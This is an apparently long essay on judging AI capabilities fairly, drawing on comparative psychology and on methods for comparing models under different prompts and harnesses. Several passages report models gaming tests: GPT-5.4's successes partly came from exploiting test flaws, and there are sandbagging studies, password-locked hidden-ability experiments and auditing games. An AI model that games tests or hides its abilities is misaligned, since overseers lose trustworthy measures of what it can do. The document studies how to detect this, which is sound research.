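An evaluator who has ruled out every cue she can think of still has to decide how to interpret the model's scores. Psychologists distinguish between lean and rich interpretations of behaviour. A lean interpretation explains the behaviour by the simplest process that could have produced it, while a rich one credits the subject with the more sophisticated ability that the behaviour seems to show.

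### Two readings of infants

At a conference in April 1997, the psychologists Marshall Haith and Elizabeth Spelke debated what infants know. Haith (1998), in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, asked how much of the thinking that researchers attributed to infants was in the infant's head and how much in the theorist's. He considered the prevailing interpretations "much too rich". Spelke (1998) was more optimistic, because researchers had adapted tools for studying human thought to children who can't yet speak.

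*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts a later dispute that illustrates the two interpretations. In 2007, J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet that repeatedly failed to climb a hill. In one scene another puppet pushed it up, and in another a third puppet pushed it down. The infants nearly always reached for the helper afterwards, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene, and suggested that the infants simply liked the bouncing. When they made the climber bounce in both scenes, the infants' choices split evenly. Hamlin replied that other changes to the show might have kept the infants from seeing that the climber had a goal. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original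 study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

Researchers can also read a failure in two ways. Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they don't know it still exists. Many later psychologists think that these infants know the toy still exists, but forget it or can't coordinate the movements to get it.

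| Result | Lean reading | Rich reading |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A simpler process produced the right answers | The subject has the ability |
| Failure | The subject lacks the ability | The subject has the ability, but something else got in the way |

### Morgan's Canon

The best-known argument for lean readings comes from C. Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist. In 1894 he proposed the rule now called Morgan's Canon, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Morgan thought his contemporaries were too quick to credit animals with reason. A dog that opens a gate by lifting the latch with its nose may have found the movement by accident and repeated it because it worked, without understanding latches.

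In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick describes several ways researchers use the Canon. Some behaviourists took it to forbid any mention of animals' thoughts. Under what he calls the Conservative Canon, researchers should accept the less sophisticated explanation whenever the evidence fits both it and a more sophisticated one. Under the Restraining Canon, they should only avoid accepting the more sophisticated one yet. After an inconclusive experiment, someone who follows the Conservative Canon concludes, at least for now, that the animal lacks the ability, whereas someone who follows the Restraining Canon can say that she doesn't know.

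Fitzpatrick rejects both versions. He agrees with the philosopher Elliott Sober, and with Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss, that crediting an animal with too little is as much an error as crediting it with too much. If people tend to overestimate animals, researchers can correct this by staying neutral until the evidence favours one side, without a rule that makes underestimating them more likely.

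Simplicity can favour either more or less sophisticated explanations, though defenders of the Canon often reply that scientists should prefer the less sophisticated ones because they are simpler. Morgan himself thought the simplest explanation of a dog's behaviour was often the one we would give for a person's. Sober points out that if humans and chimpanzees behave alike, the hypothesis that they inherited one sophisticated ability may require fewer evolutionary changes than the hypothesis that each evolved a different mechanism. Explaining behaviour by learned associations may also require extra assumptions about what the animal has experienced.

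Another defence is that simple processes are more common in nature, and therefore more likely in any given case. Fitzpatrick accepts this for some species, since a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for the fly to reflect on its own thoughts. But he objects to applying this presumption to every animal, including close relatives of humans. He also worries that it could hinder research. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees tell one another where food is, when he could have settled for the simpler explanation that they follow the scent of returning bees.

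The presumption can also come from statistics. Researchers often call the simpler explanation the "null hypothesis" and keep it until an experiment rejects it. *Not Null Enough* (Bausman and Halina, 2018) argues that the label does not justify this. A statistical null hypothesis gets special treatment because of the mathematics and design of a particular test. The claim that an animal uses a simple process has no such justification, so it needs evidence like any other claim.

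Fitzpatrick would replace the Canon with Evidentialism, under which researchers should not endorse an explanation, simple or sophisticated, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. Karin-D'Arcy had earlier defended the Canon by arguing that it makes psychologists design better experiments. Fitzpatrick replies that researchers who favour simple explanations need the same pressure.

Morgan's own reasoning may have been better than his critics thought. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) say he assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both assumptions hold, behaviour that the lower faculty can fully explain gives little reason to suppose that the higher one evolved too. They present this as a good argument within Morgan's framework but don't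 endorse the Canon. The argument doesn't transfer easily to language models, because they acquire their abilities through training rather than evolution and can have trouble with steps that people find trivial.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gave lean explanations a more qualified defence in *Simple minds* (2012). She agreed that nobody had justified the Canon, but warned against neglecting associative learning, which is widespread among animals and also shapes complex human behaviour. She proposed stating both explanations precisely enough that they predict different results, then running the experiment. This is close to Fitzpatrick's principle, and it means testing the lean explanation rather than assuming it.

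When researchers judge other minds, they may also define mental abilities by the human case and exaggerate how well humans do. Millière and Rathkopf cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for this, "anthropofabulation". An evaluator can avoid this exaggeration by giving people the same test, as Ying and colleagues did when they found how often people disagree with the official answers.

### Chimpanzees and monkeys that memorised the answers

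In a matching task, an animal sees a sample picture and must then choose the same picture from several others. In 1967, D. N. Farrer reported that three chimpanzees had learned to do this accurately. The rich reading would be that they understood sameness, but each of his 24 problems always showed the same pictures in the same places, with the same right answer. When Farrer left out the sample, the chimpanzees still chose correctly. They did worse when he faded out parts of the display or reversed the symbols, which suggests that they recognised each display as a whole. *Position* says they had learned 17 separate rules, but other researchers say they memorised all 24 problems.

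Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos (1975), in *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey*, found that animals of one species may solve the same task in different ways. They trained 21 monkeys on 40 two-choice problems, using mild shocks to discourage mistakes, and sometimes left out the sample. Eleven monkeys had memorised the answers, while the other ten needed the sample and so were really matching. Both groups took about the same number of trials to become accurate, so neither scores nor speed of learning showed which method a monkey used.

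The number of problems affected how the monkeys solved them. All five monkeys trained on ten problems memorised them, as did four of the five trained on 20. One monkey memorised 200 problems with four choices each and got 98% right without seeing a sample. But when Bruner and colleagues varied the position and identity of the right answer and shuffled the order of the problems, none of the 13 monkeys trained this way from the start relied on memory.

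The lean reading was right about how eleven of the 21 monkeys solved the original problems, but those monkeys could still learn to match. Once they faced a larger set in which every problem appeared in all its variations, they matched as accurately as the others and needed no more training overall than the others did. So when a subject succeeds by a simple method, that doesn't show that it had no other method or couldn't learn one.

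An evaluator can easily copy the test without the sample by deleting the question from a multiple-choice item and leaving only the options. If a model still chooses correctly much more often than chance, its score does not depend entirely on solving the question.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group found a similar problem in models from 2025. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle centres on a basic concept, such as inside and outside. The group asked people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the new grid.

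When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. At these rates, if a person and a model each solved 80 puzzles out of 100, the person would state the intended rule for 72 of them and the model for 56, even though their scores were equal.

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that the rules the models stated almost always described the grids they produced, including the wrong ones. This is good evidence that the rules were connected with the answers and weren't just unrelated stories, though it doesn't fully reveal how the models found those answers.

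The remaining 30% includes two kinds of rule that deserve different treatment. Some didn't fit the examples and gave the right grid by luck. Others fitted every example but ignored the intended concept. The models received each colour as a number, and their unintended rules often relied on details such as individual colours or properties of these numbers, which were supposed to be arbitrary. A few examples usually fit many rules, so it seems harsh to call a rule wrong just because the designer had a different one in mind.

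Millière and Rathkopf count an unfamiliar method as competence if it is general, and they use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a method merely because people don't use it. An evaluator can check how general a model's method is by changing the number that stands for each colour. A model that has grasped the relation between the shapes should still succeed, while one that relies on the numbers will probably fail. If a method still works after many such changes, the model has a real ability, even if no person would solve the puzzles that way.

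But a method can also be unacceptable because it avoids the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and discounting these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Finding such a flaw may take considerable skill, but the tests were meant to measure other skills.

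Some failures on ConceptARC also support a rich reading. The models did badly when they received pictures instead of numbers, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged, for example, the size of the grid. An evaluator who counts only correct grids would miss this partial success.

### Reading two models by different standards

The most important bias in comparing models is reading one model's success under a tailored setup richly while reading another's failure under an untailored setup as a lack of ability. An evaluator who searched for a better prompt only for A might say that A could always do the 80 tasks it passed with that prompt, and that B can't do the 40 it failed with the common prompt. But A failed 60 tasks with the common prompt, and the evaluator disregarded many of those failures after finding A a better prompt.

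A little probability shows how far this bias can distort a conclusion. Suppose the evaluator thinks at first that each model is as likely as not to have some ability. She tests A with a tailored prompt that might contain a cue. A model with the ability would pass with probability 0.8, and one without it would pass with probability 0.4, thanks to the cue. A passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A has the ability is now

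0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

She tests B with the common prompt, which doesn't suit it. A model with the ability would fail with probability 0.5, and one without it would fail with probability 0.95. B fails, and the probability that B has the ability is

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.34.

The results favour A by only 67% to 34%. By reading A richly and B leanly, she treats these probabilities as if they were 100% and 0%.

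A control can make A's success much more informative. Suppose the evaluator uses a prompt from someone who has never seen the test items, and this cuts a model's chance of passing without the ability from 0.4 to 0.05. If A passes with this prompt, the probability that it has the ability is 94%. The control doesn't make B's result more informative, because the common prompt may have failed to elicit an ability that B has.

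The result also depends on her starting probability. If she began by assuming that only one model in ten has the ability, A's original success would raise the probability to 18%, and its success with the control to 64%. Starting that low is reasonable if she has evidence that the ability is rare, such as failures by similar models under well-suited prompts. Having spent months working with A is not by itself a good reason to start low for B and not for A.

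### When failure shows absence

It is harder to show that a subject lacks an ability than that it has one. In the 1980s, Euan Macphail argued that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any non-human vertebrates that contextual factors, such as perception, motivation and the movements a task requires, could not explain. If pigeons failed a task where monkeys succeeded, the pigeons might have seen the test pictures less clearly or cared less about the food reward.

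Critics charged that no experiment could refute Macphail's claim, because its defenders could always suggest another factor. The charge is fair if they never have to say which factor they mean or test whether it matters. Equality is then accepted by default, which is the same fault as accepting the simpler mind by default under the Conservative Canon.

It is more useful as a warning against stopping too soon. In *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, Katz, Wright and Bodily cite Macphail to argue that researchers should suspend judgement until they know whether two species' performance depends on the same variables, because a failure may be due to the procedure. Their own experiments show how this can happen.

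Katz and colleagues trained monkeys and pigeons to judge whether two pictures were the same or different, then tested them with new pictures. After training with only eight pictures, the pigeons could not apply the rule to new ones, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that they had no concept of sameness. Katz and colleagues then gradually added more pictures to the training set. The monkeys did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones once the set had grown to 128, and the pigeons did so at 256. Other pigeons trained for just as long with the original eight pictures never succeeded with new ones, so the improvement came from the variety of pictures rather than the amount of practice.

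A small change in procedure could matter as much, even one that few people would have expected to be important. In a matching task with only three pictures, pigeons that had to peck the sample 20 times before choosing could match new pictures as accurately as familiar ones, but pigeons that pecked it once or not at all could not.

The pigeons still needed about twice as many pictures. Katz and colleagues conclude that species may differ more in how quickly they learn such concepts than in whether they can. Similarly, an evaluator might find that two models can both do a task but that one needs much more elicitation. She should report the difference in how much elicitation they needed, because if she had stopped searching earlier, it would have looked as if only one model could do the task.

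An evaluator can keep a rich reading of failure open to refutation by requiring anyone who suspects an obstacle to name it and predict what will happen without it. If someone thinks that model B fails because of the answer format, she can change the format and check whether B's score rises. If it doesn't, that explanation has lost its support. An unnamed obstacle that persists through every change of setup would make a capable model fail as often as an incapable one, so no failure could be evidence that a model lacks the capability.

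A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call "sandbagging". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do so by suggesting that high scores might lead its developers to remove the ability or block the model's release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples with this threat, Apollo's researchers found at least moderate signs in the written reasoning that the model recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the samples without it. The correct answers suggest that the model didn't sandbag on this test, but they are weaker evidence about how a model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

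### Hidden abilities that researchers planted

An evaluator usually can't tell how often her elicitation methods miss an ability, because she doesn't know what abilities the model has. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves and then trying to recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Further training on a few high-quality examples of the task was often enough. It sometimes also brought back abilities the examples didn't cover, including ones locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples and could only grade the models' own attempts, rewarding the better attempts still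 often worked, but less reliably.

The way researchers hide an ability affects how hard it is to recover. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared ordinary password-locked models with models locked by "circuit breaking", which disrupts the internal activity that the ability depends on unless the password is present. It tested three ways of recovering the abilities: prompting, steering (altering a model's internal state while it runs) and further training. On multiple-choice questions, suitable prompts worked for both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only further training recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models, so someone who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that these models could not do the task.

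In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute had one team prepare five models, some of which concealed their abilities. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Further training on a single correct example consistently restored the full performance of the models that were concealing abilities. But it sometimes raised the scores of the honest models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been concealing an ability.

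These experiments make it possible to estimate how strongly a failure indicates that a model lacks an ability. If a method recovers nine out of ten planted abilities, and recovers unplanted ones equally often, a model with the ability would fail with probability 0.1, instead of the 0.5 assumed for B under the common prompt. Assuming even prior odds and a 0.95 probability of failure for a model without the ability, as before, a failure would reduce the probability that B has the ability to about 10%, compared with 34% after the original failure.

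Further training might teach the ability instead of revealing it, which makes a success more ambiguous but has little effect on how to interpret a failure. If the training taught the task to one in five models that couldn't do it before, the probability that B has the ability after a failure would be 11% instead of 10%. To investigate whether a success came from the training, an evaluator could give the same examples to a model that she has strong reason to think lacks the ability. If that model improves as much, the examples are probably teaching the task.

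The estimate assumes that natural obstacles resemble planted ones, which is uncertain. Researchers plant an obstacle by training the model, so it isn't surprising that a little more training can often remove it. An ability that has never been easy to use might be harder to bring out. If a method fails to recover abilities hidden by planted obstacles, there is little reason to trust its negative results, but a method that recovers them all may still miss others. The method that works best also requires correct examples, which may not exist for a task that no person can do.

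### Scores that are still rising

Sometimes the results themselves show that a failure is not evidence that a model lacks a capability. The AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks and increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. OpenAI reports that this improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the largest budget tested. A score on such a curve is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the model could probably do more with a larger budget.

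Lower bounds on two models' capabilities can't determine which model could do more. Suppose the evaluator gives models A and B their own prompts and different amounts of time to work.

| Working time | Tasks A solves | Tasks B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78 | 50 |
| 2 hours | 80 | 60 |
| 4 hours | 80 | 70 |

A is ahead at every budget she tested, so a buyer who never allows more than four hours can choose A. But B has solved ten more tasks with each doubling of the time, while A has stopped improving. B might catch up at eight hours, or it might level off at 72 tasks. A safety evaluator worried about attackers who have a week should not report that A is the more capable model.

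A flat curve doesn't necessarily show a model's limit either. A's score may have stopped rising because its harness loses information on long tasks, in which case more time won't help but a better harness might. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness used compaction to prevent such losses. The curve shows the effect of a larger budget under one setup, so the evaluator has to vary the setup too before treating the plateau as evidence of a limit.

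The number of attempts is also part of the budget. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts will usually fail if it gets only one. If the attempts are independent, it has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14, and it needs 20 on average to get its first success. For an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt has worked, what matters is the price of those 20 attempts, which is about $200 if each costs $10. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

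## What equal conditions can mean

Evaluators often promise to compare models under equal conditions, but they could hold several different things equal. They could give the models the same prompt, spend the same effort looking for a good prompt for each, or use the best known prompt for each. All three methods are fair in some sense, but they don't all produce the same winner for the fictitious models A and B.

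### Five comparison rules

Let *S*(*m*, *p*) be the score of model *m* under setup *p*, where *p* no longer stands for a proportion. Model A scores 40 with the common prompt, 80 with its own prompt and 42 with B's prompt. Model B scores 60, 58 and 70 with the same prompts in the same order. A comparison rule determines which of these scores count and how to combine them.

| Comparison rule | Score that counts for model *m* | A | B |
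|---|---|---|---|
| One common setup | *S*(*m*, *c*), where *c* is the same setup for every model | 40 | 60 |
| Average over a shared set | The mean of *S*(*m*, *p*) over a set of setups used for every model | 54 | 62.7 |
| Expected best of *k* | The highest *S*(*m*, *p*) to expect after trying *k* setups on *m* | 62.9 if *k* = 2, 68.7 if *k* = 3 | 65.3 if *k* = 2, 67.0 if *k* = 3 |
| Strongest setup known | The highest *S*(*m*, *p*) that anyone has obtained for *m* | 80 | 70 |
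| Production setup | *S*(*m*, *d*), where *d* is the product in which *m*'s provider offers it | none | none |

B wins under the first two rules and A under the fourth. Under the third, B wins if the evaluator tries two prompts on each model, and A wins if she tries three. The fifth rule doesn't apply, because nobody sells A or B.

### One common setup

Giving every model the same tasks, prompt, tools and budget shows which one does better under those particular conditions. Any difference in scores beyond chance must come from the models, and nobody can have favoured one by working harder to elicit its capabilities. The method also takes little work, since each new model needs only one round of testing.

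The main objection is that the evaluator has to choose the setup, and that choice may decide which model wins. If she had happened to write A's prompt first and used it for both models, A would have won by 80 to 58.

Some models also can't use the common setup. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most models in one simple harness for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's estimates of the length of task a model can complete. They used slightly different harnesses for OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, which seemed to struggle with tools and with acting on feedback. GPT-2, a model from 2019, couldn't run in the simple harness because it can't take in enough text. They gave it a score of zero on the longer tasks without testing it, a reasonable inference because a far more capable successor had scored zero on them.

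Even when every model can use the setup, it is hard to keep the conditions the same. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three harnesses across five models on tasks that require searching the web and reading files. He had planned to give every harness the same tools, but one kept a different web browser. The search tool in the other two used each provider's own search service if it had one, so models from different providers may have searched with different engines. He also turned off extended reasoning for every model, partly because its cost was unpredictable. This treated the models equally, but may have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

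### The average over a shared set

An evaluator can avoid depending on one prompt by testing every model with many. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues did this in *State of What Art?* (2024), using a language model to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and keeping roughly 200 versions per task after removing the faulty ones. They recommend the average score to developers presenting a new model, because it shows how well the model performs across different wordings. The average would also suit a company whose staff word their prompts in their own ways. The main advantage of averaging is that no single lucky or unlucky wording can decide the result.

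But the average depends on which prompts it includes. If the evaluator added two near-copies of A's prompt to the original three, A would average 64.4 and B 60.8, so A would take the lead although neither model had changed. Paraphrases written by a language model may also differ from what real users type.

The average is also of little use to a company that will choose one prompt and keep it. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that two models shared the highest best score, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across all the wordings. They recommend that such a company compare the models' best scores over the shared set. They also propose a combined score for services with many uses, such as chatbots:

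combined score = highest × (1 − (highest − average)).

With scores written as proportions, A gets 0.80 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.59 and B gets 0.70 × (1 − 0.07) = 0.65, so B wins. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark in Italian, uses all three measures. The combined score rewards consistency, but how much it does so is a matter of convention, and a slightly different formula could make A the winner.

### The expected best of *k* setups

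Suppose the evaluator has time to try *k* prompts on each model and keeps the best one for each. To calculate each model's expected performance, assume that she draws prompts at random from the shared set, with replacement.

Arrange a model's scores in ascending order as *v*(1), *v*(2) and so on, and let *F*(*v*) be the proportion of prompts that give a score of *v* or less. The best of *k* draws is at most *v* only if every draw is at most *v*, which has probability *F*(*v*)^*k*. The probability that the best draw is exactly *v*(*i*) is therefore *F*(*v*(*i*))^*k* − *F*(*v*(*i*−1))^*k*, where *F*(*v*(0)) is zero. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected best score:

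*E*(*k*) = Σ *v*(*i*) × [*F*(*v*(*i*))^*k* − *F*(*v*(*i*−1))^*k*].

A's scores in order are 40, 42 and 80, and *F* takes the values 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With two draws, the probabilities that each score is the best are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so A's expected best is (40 + 126 + 400) / 9 = 62.9. B's is (58 + 180 + 350) / 9 = 65.3.

| Prompts tried on each model | A's expected best | B's expected best |
|---|---|---|
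| 1 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| 2 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 72.5 | 68.0 |
| 10 | 79.3 | 69.8 |

With one draw, the expected best score is the average. As the number of draws grows, it approaches the model's highest score. The curve therefore runs from the average, where B leads, to the strongest known setup, where A leads, and shows how many draws it takes for A to overtake B.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues introduced this kind of curve in *Show Your Work* (2019) and applied it to the settings that researchers choose before training a model, such as how quickly it should learn. In one experiment, they trained two kinds of program to judge the sentiment of sentences, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten settings, and a neural network had the higher score for larger budgets.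 A researcher who reported only the best of 50 would have recommended the neural network even to someone who could try only five settings. Producing the curve requires no extra training, because it uses results that researchers already have from their search.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula's estimates are too low on average when the setups tested are only a sample of those available, because it allows for drawing the same setup twice, which wastes an attempt. The paper's correction counts only sets of different setups. With three prompts there are three possible pairs, and A's best score is 42 in one pair and 80 in the other two, for an average of 67.3. B's average is 66.7. A would then already lead at two prompts, though the lead is too small for three prompts to confirm.

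A more serious objection is that people rarely search for prompts at random. A good engineer reads the wrong answers and changes the prompt to prevent them, so her tenth attempt should be better than her first. Two of the three prompts in the table also came from a deliberate search. The chance of drawing A's prompt is one in three only because the evaluator put it in a set of three. If the set had also contained 50 ordinary prompts, A would have needed many more draws to overtake B. The curve is most trustworthy when a computer draws setups from a range the researchers fixed in advance.

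### The strongest setup known for each model

Comparing models in their strongest known setups shows how much people have got each one to do so far. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that companies should compare models this way when choosing one for an application. Companies commonly adapt their prompts to the model they use, so a comparison with one unadapted prompt may lead them to choose a model that would come second in practice. When Sadjoli and colleagues used software to improve the prompt for each of five models, their ranking often changed.

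A similar argument applies to safety testing. METR's guidelines for elicitation recommend using whichever version of a model and its harness scores highest, because someone who steals a model can adapt it, and many users of a public model will try to improve its performance.

The main objection is that the strongest known setup depends on who has looked for one and how hard. As Starace points out, if one team tests a model in its best harness and another team tests a different model in its own, the result reflects the quality of the harnesses as well as the models. A's lead of 80 to 70 might disappear if a better engineer worked on B.

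Choosing the highest of several scores also inflates the result through luck. This selection bias doesn't cancel out even if the evaluator tries equally many prompts on each model. Suppose one model solves 60% of tasks and another 95%, whatever the prompt. If she tries 20 prompts on each with 100 tasks, and luck is independent across prompts, the first model's best score will be about 69 and the second's between 98 and 99. The gap will appear to be about 30 points instead of 35, because a model near 100% has less room to gain from luck. In practice luck isn't independent across prompts, so the effect is smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new tasks, which removes the bias but can't make up for a poor search for prompts.

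As a partial safeguard against a poor search, METR's guidelines call for evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and METR suggests having another team try to improve it. A comparison would be considerably more convincing if evaluators made this declaration about both models and an outside team failed to improve either score much.

### Each provider's own product

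Most people use models in products that the providers designed, such as the programming harnesses Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic. Comparing the models in these products shows which provider's system works better for its customers. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in practical ability came from such harnesses rather than from better models. It also argues that METR's estimates miss this improvement because METR uses its own harnesses.

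METR (2026) investigated whether providers' harnesses would have produced better results. One of its researchers compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple harness in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The researcher also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, which has the model propose several actions and rate them before taking one. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

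One likely reason is that these products usually work with a person checking on them, whereas METR's tests run without anyone present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. The products may therefore still be better for customers, despite these results. To find out how well a product works, an evaluator should include a person in the test if customers will normally check on it.

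The main objection to this rule is that it can't separate the model from the product. A company that buys the whole product may not mind. But if B is a mediocre model whose provider has excellent engineers, B's lead is weak evidence of how it would do in software that the buyer writes herself. The provider can also change the product, so the comparison may soon be out of date.

### What an equal budget should hold equal

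The expected-best rule assumes that both models have the same elicitation budget, and comparing the strongest known setups is more convincing if the budgets are equal. But a budget can be measured in prompts, working hours, money or compute, and two budgets that are equal by one measure may be unequal by another.

The number of prompts is the easiest condition to count. Sadjoli and colleagues gave each model the same optimising program, with the same limits on how many examples it could use. This ruled out favouritism by the staff, but it didn't make the searches equally successful. The program lowered some models' scores and in one case produced no new prompt. It also relied on GPT-4o to criticise the prompts for all five models, and GPT-4o's advice may have suited some better than others.

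Giving each model equal staff time accounts for how people learn as they search, but it is difficult when new models keep appearing. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for every other model. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound and say that good elicitation can make a very large difference. They estimated that o1 could complete tasks that take a person about 39 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A few weeks of work on the newer version might have narrowed that gap. The work on the original version may also have shaped the setup for most of the other models, since they used the same harness.

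The uneven tuning does less damage to the paper's main finding, that the length of task models can complete doubled about every seven months. A poorly tuned model moves only one point on a six-year trend. Uneven tuning would matter more if newer models had consistently received more tuning than older ones, because the trend would look steeper than it was.

Evaluators can add up working hours and computing by measuring both in money. Suppose that one run through the tasks costs $20 with A and $200 with B. A budget of $2,000 then buys 100 runs with A but ten with B. Giving both models the same budget seems fair to a buyer, who will have to pay those prices anyway. A scientist who wants to know what the models have learned would probably object that she can't infer anything about a model's abilities from its price.

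A token budget limits how much text a model can process, but the same budget may be plenty for one model and too small for another. METR's researcher gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 16 million, whichever harness the model used. Because Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, the researcher repeated the test with 32 million tokens. The estimate barely changed, which is good evidence that the smaller budget had not limited Opus 4.5's performance much.

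That check resembles how Bitterman dealt with hunger in fish and rats. He varied it instead of trying to equate it, and the evaluator can do the same with A and B. After four draws, A's expected best is 72.5, higher than B's score with any of the three prompts. So if A gets at least four draws, she doesn't need to know how many draws for B would be a fair match. But this holds only for the three prompts in the set, and someone might still find a better one for B.

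Prior familiarity is the hardest condition to make equal because most of it predates the test. An engineer who has used A every day for a year starts with a good idea of what works, even if she records only an hour of work on the prompt. That knowledge may not help her with B. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Leaderboards* that a change that improved the sorting of user requests by 4.6 percentage points in one system lowered it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third. They conclude that a tuned prompt is specific to the system it was tuned on.

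Providers have the greatest advantage of this kind, because they know how they trained the model and have usually tested it for months. METR's guidelines say that AI laboratories should have significantly better harnesses than the basic ones METR publishes. Providers can share some of what they know. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex for outside testers. Such help makes a test of one model more informative, but it can make a comparison less fair if the other model's provider offers nothing similar. An evaluator could ask every provider for advice by the same deadline, though a large company will probably have more to offer than a small one.

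### Strong elicitation and controlled comparison

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook bases the choice of setup on the claim an evaluator wants to make. It distinguishes claims about capability, claims about how models compare, and claims about how well safeguards resist attack. The first two correspond to different comparison rules.

When a report makes a claim about capability under strong elicitation, such as "A can do tasks of this type", OpenAI wants it to describe the harness, tools, budget and any elicitation guidance, and to explain why the setup is credible. A controlled comparison, such as "A outperforms B under a shared setup", must use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen beforehand.

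Two models' scores under strong elicitation don't give a sound ranking of their capabilities, since each score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Without a thorough search for a better prompt, a score of 70 doesn't show that a model can't reach 80.

OpenAI's definition of a controlled comparison also allows opposite results. If the evaluator uses only the common prompt, B wins 60 to 40. If she chooses all three prompts beforehand and counts each model's best score, A wins 80 to 70. Both comparisons seem to meet OpenAI's requirements, so a reader can't tell from the word "controlled" which rule the evaluator followed.

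OpenAI gives METR's estimates as an example of an appropriately fixed setup, with shared tasks, shared scoring and a small set of reusable harnesses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a slightly more flexible process. Staff first test each model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures that don't reflect the model's real ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set. This is closer to giving each model the best of a few setups than to giving all of them the same one. It is a sensible compromise, but the results still depend on how much work staff put into the practice stage for each model.

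OpenAI acknowledges that a harness made for each system and task would be ideal for elicitation, but considers it impractical. It suggests its own Codex as one harness that evaluators could use for models from different companies. Codex is open source, so competitors can inspect it. But METR's researcher notes that OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models, and using it for every model could resemble the row of the table in which both models get A's prompt. GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in Triframe, so OpenAI's models may gain little from it, but that result doesn't show how well other companies' models would do in Codex. An evaluator could find out by testing each model in several providers' harnesses.

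High scores help OpenAI sell a model, but on a test of dangerous abilities they may mean the company has to add safeguards or delay a release. By asking outside testers to run its models in Codex at least once, OpenAI makes the testers less likely to underestimate such abilities. Evaluators can accept a provider's advice on bringing out its own model's abilities, since they can check whether the advice raises the score on new tasks. They should be more cautious about letting a provider choose the setup for its competitors' models.

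## How far rankings move when the setup changes

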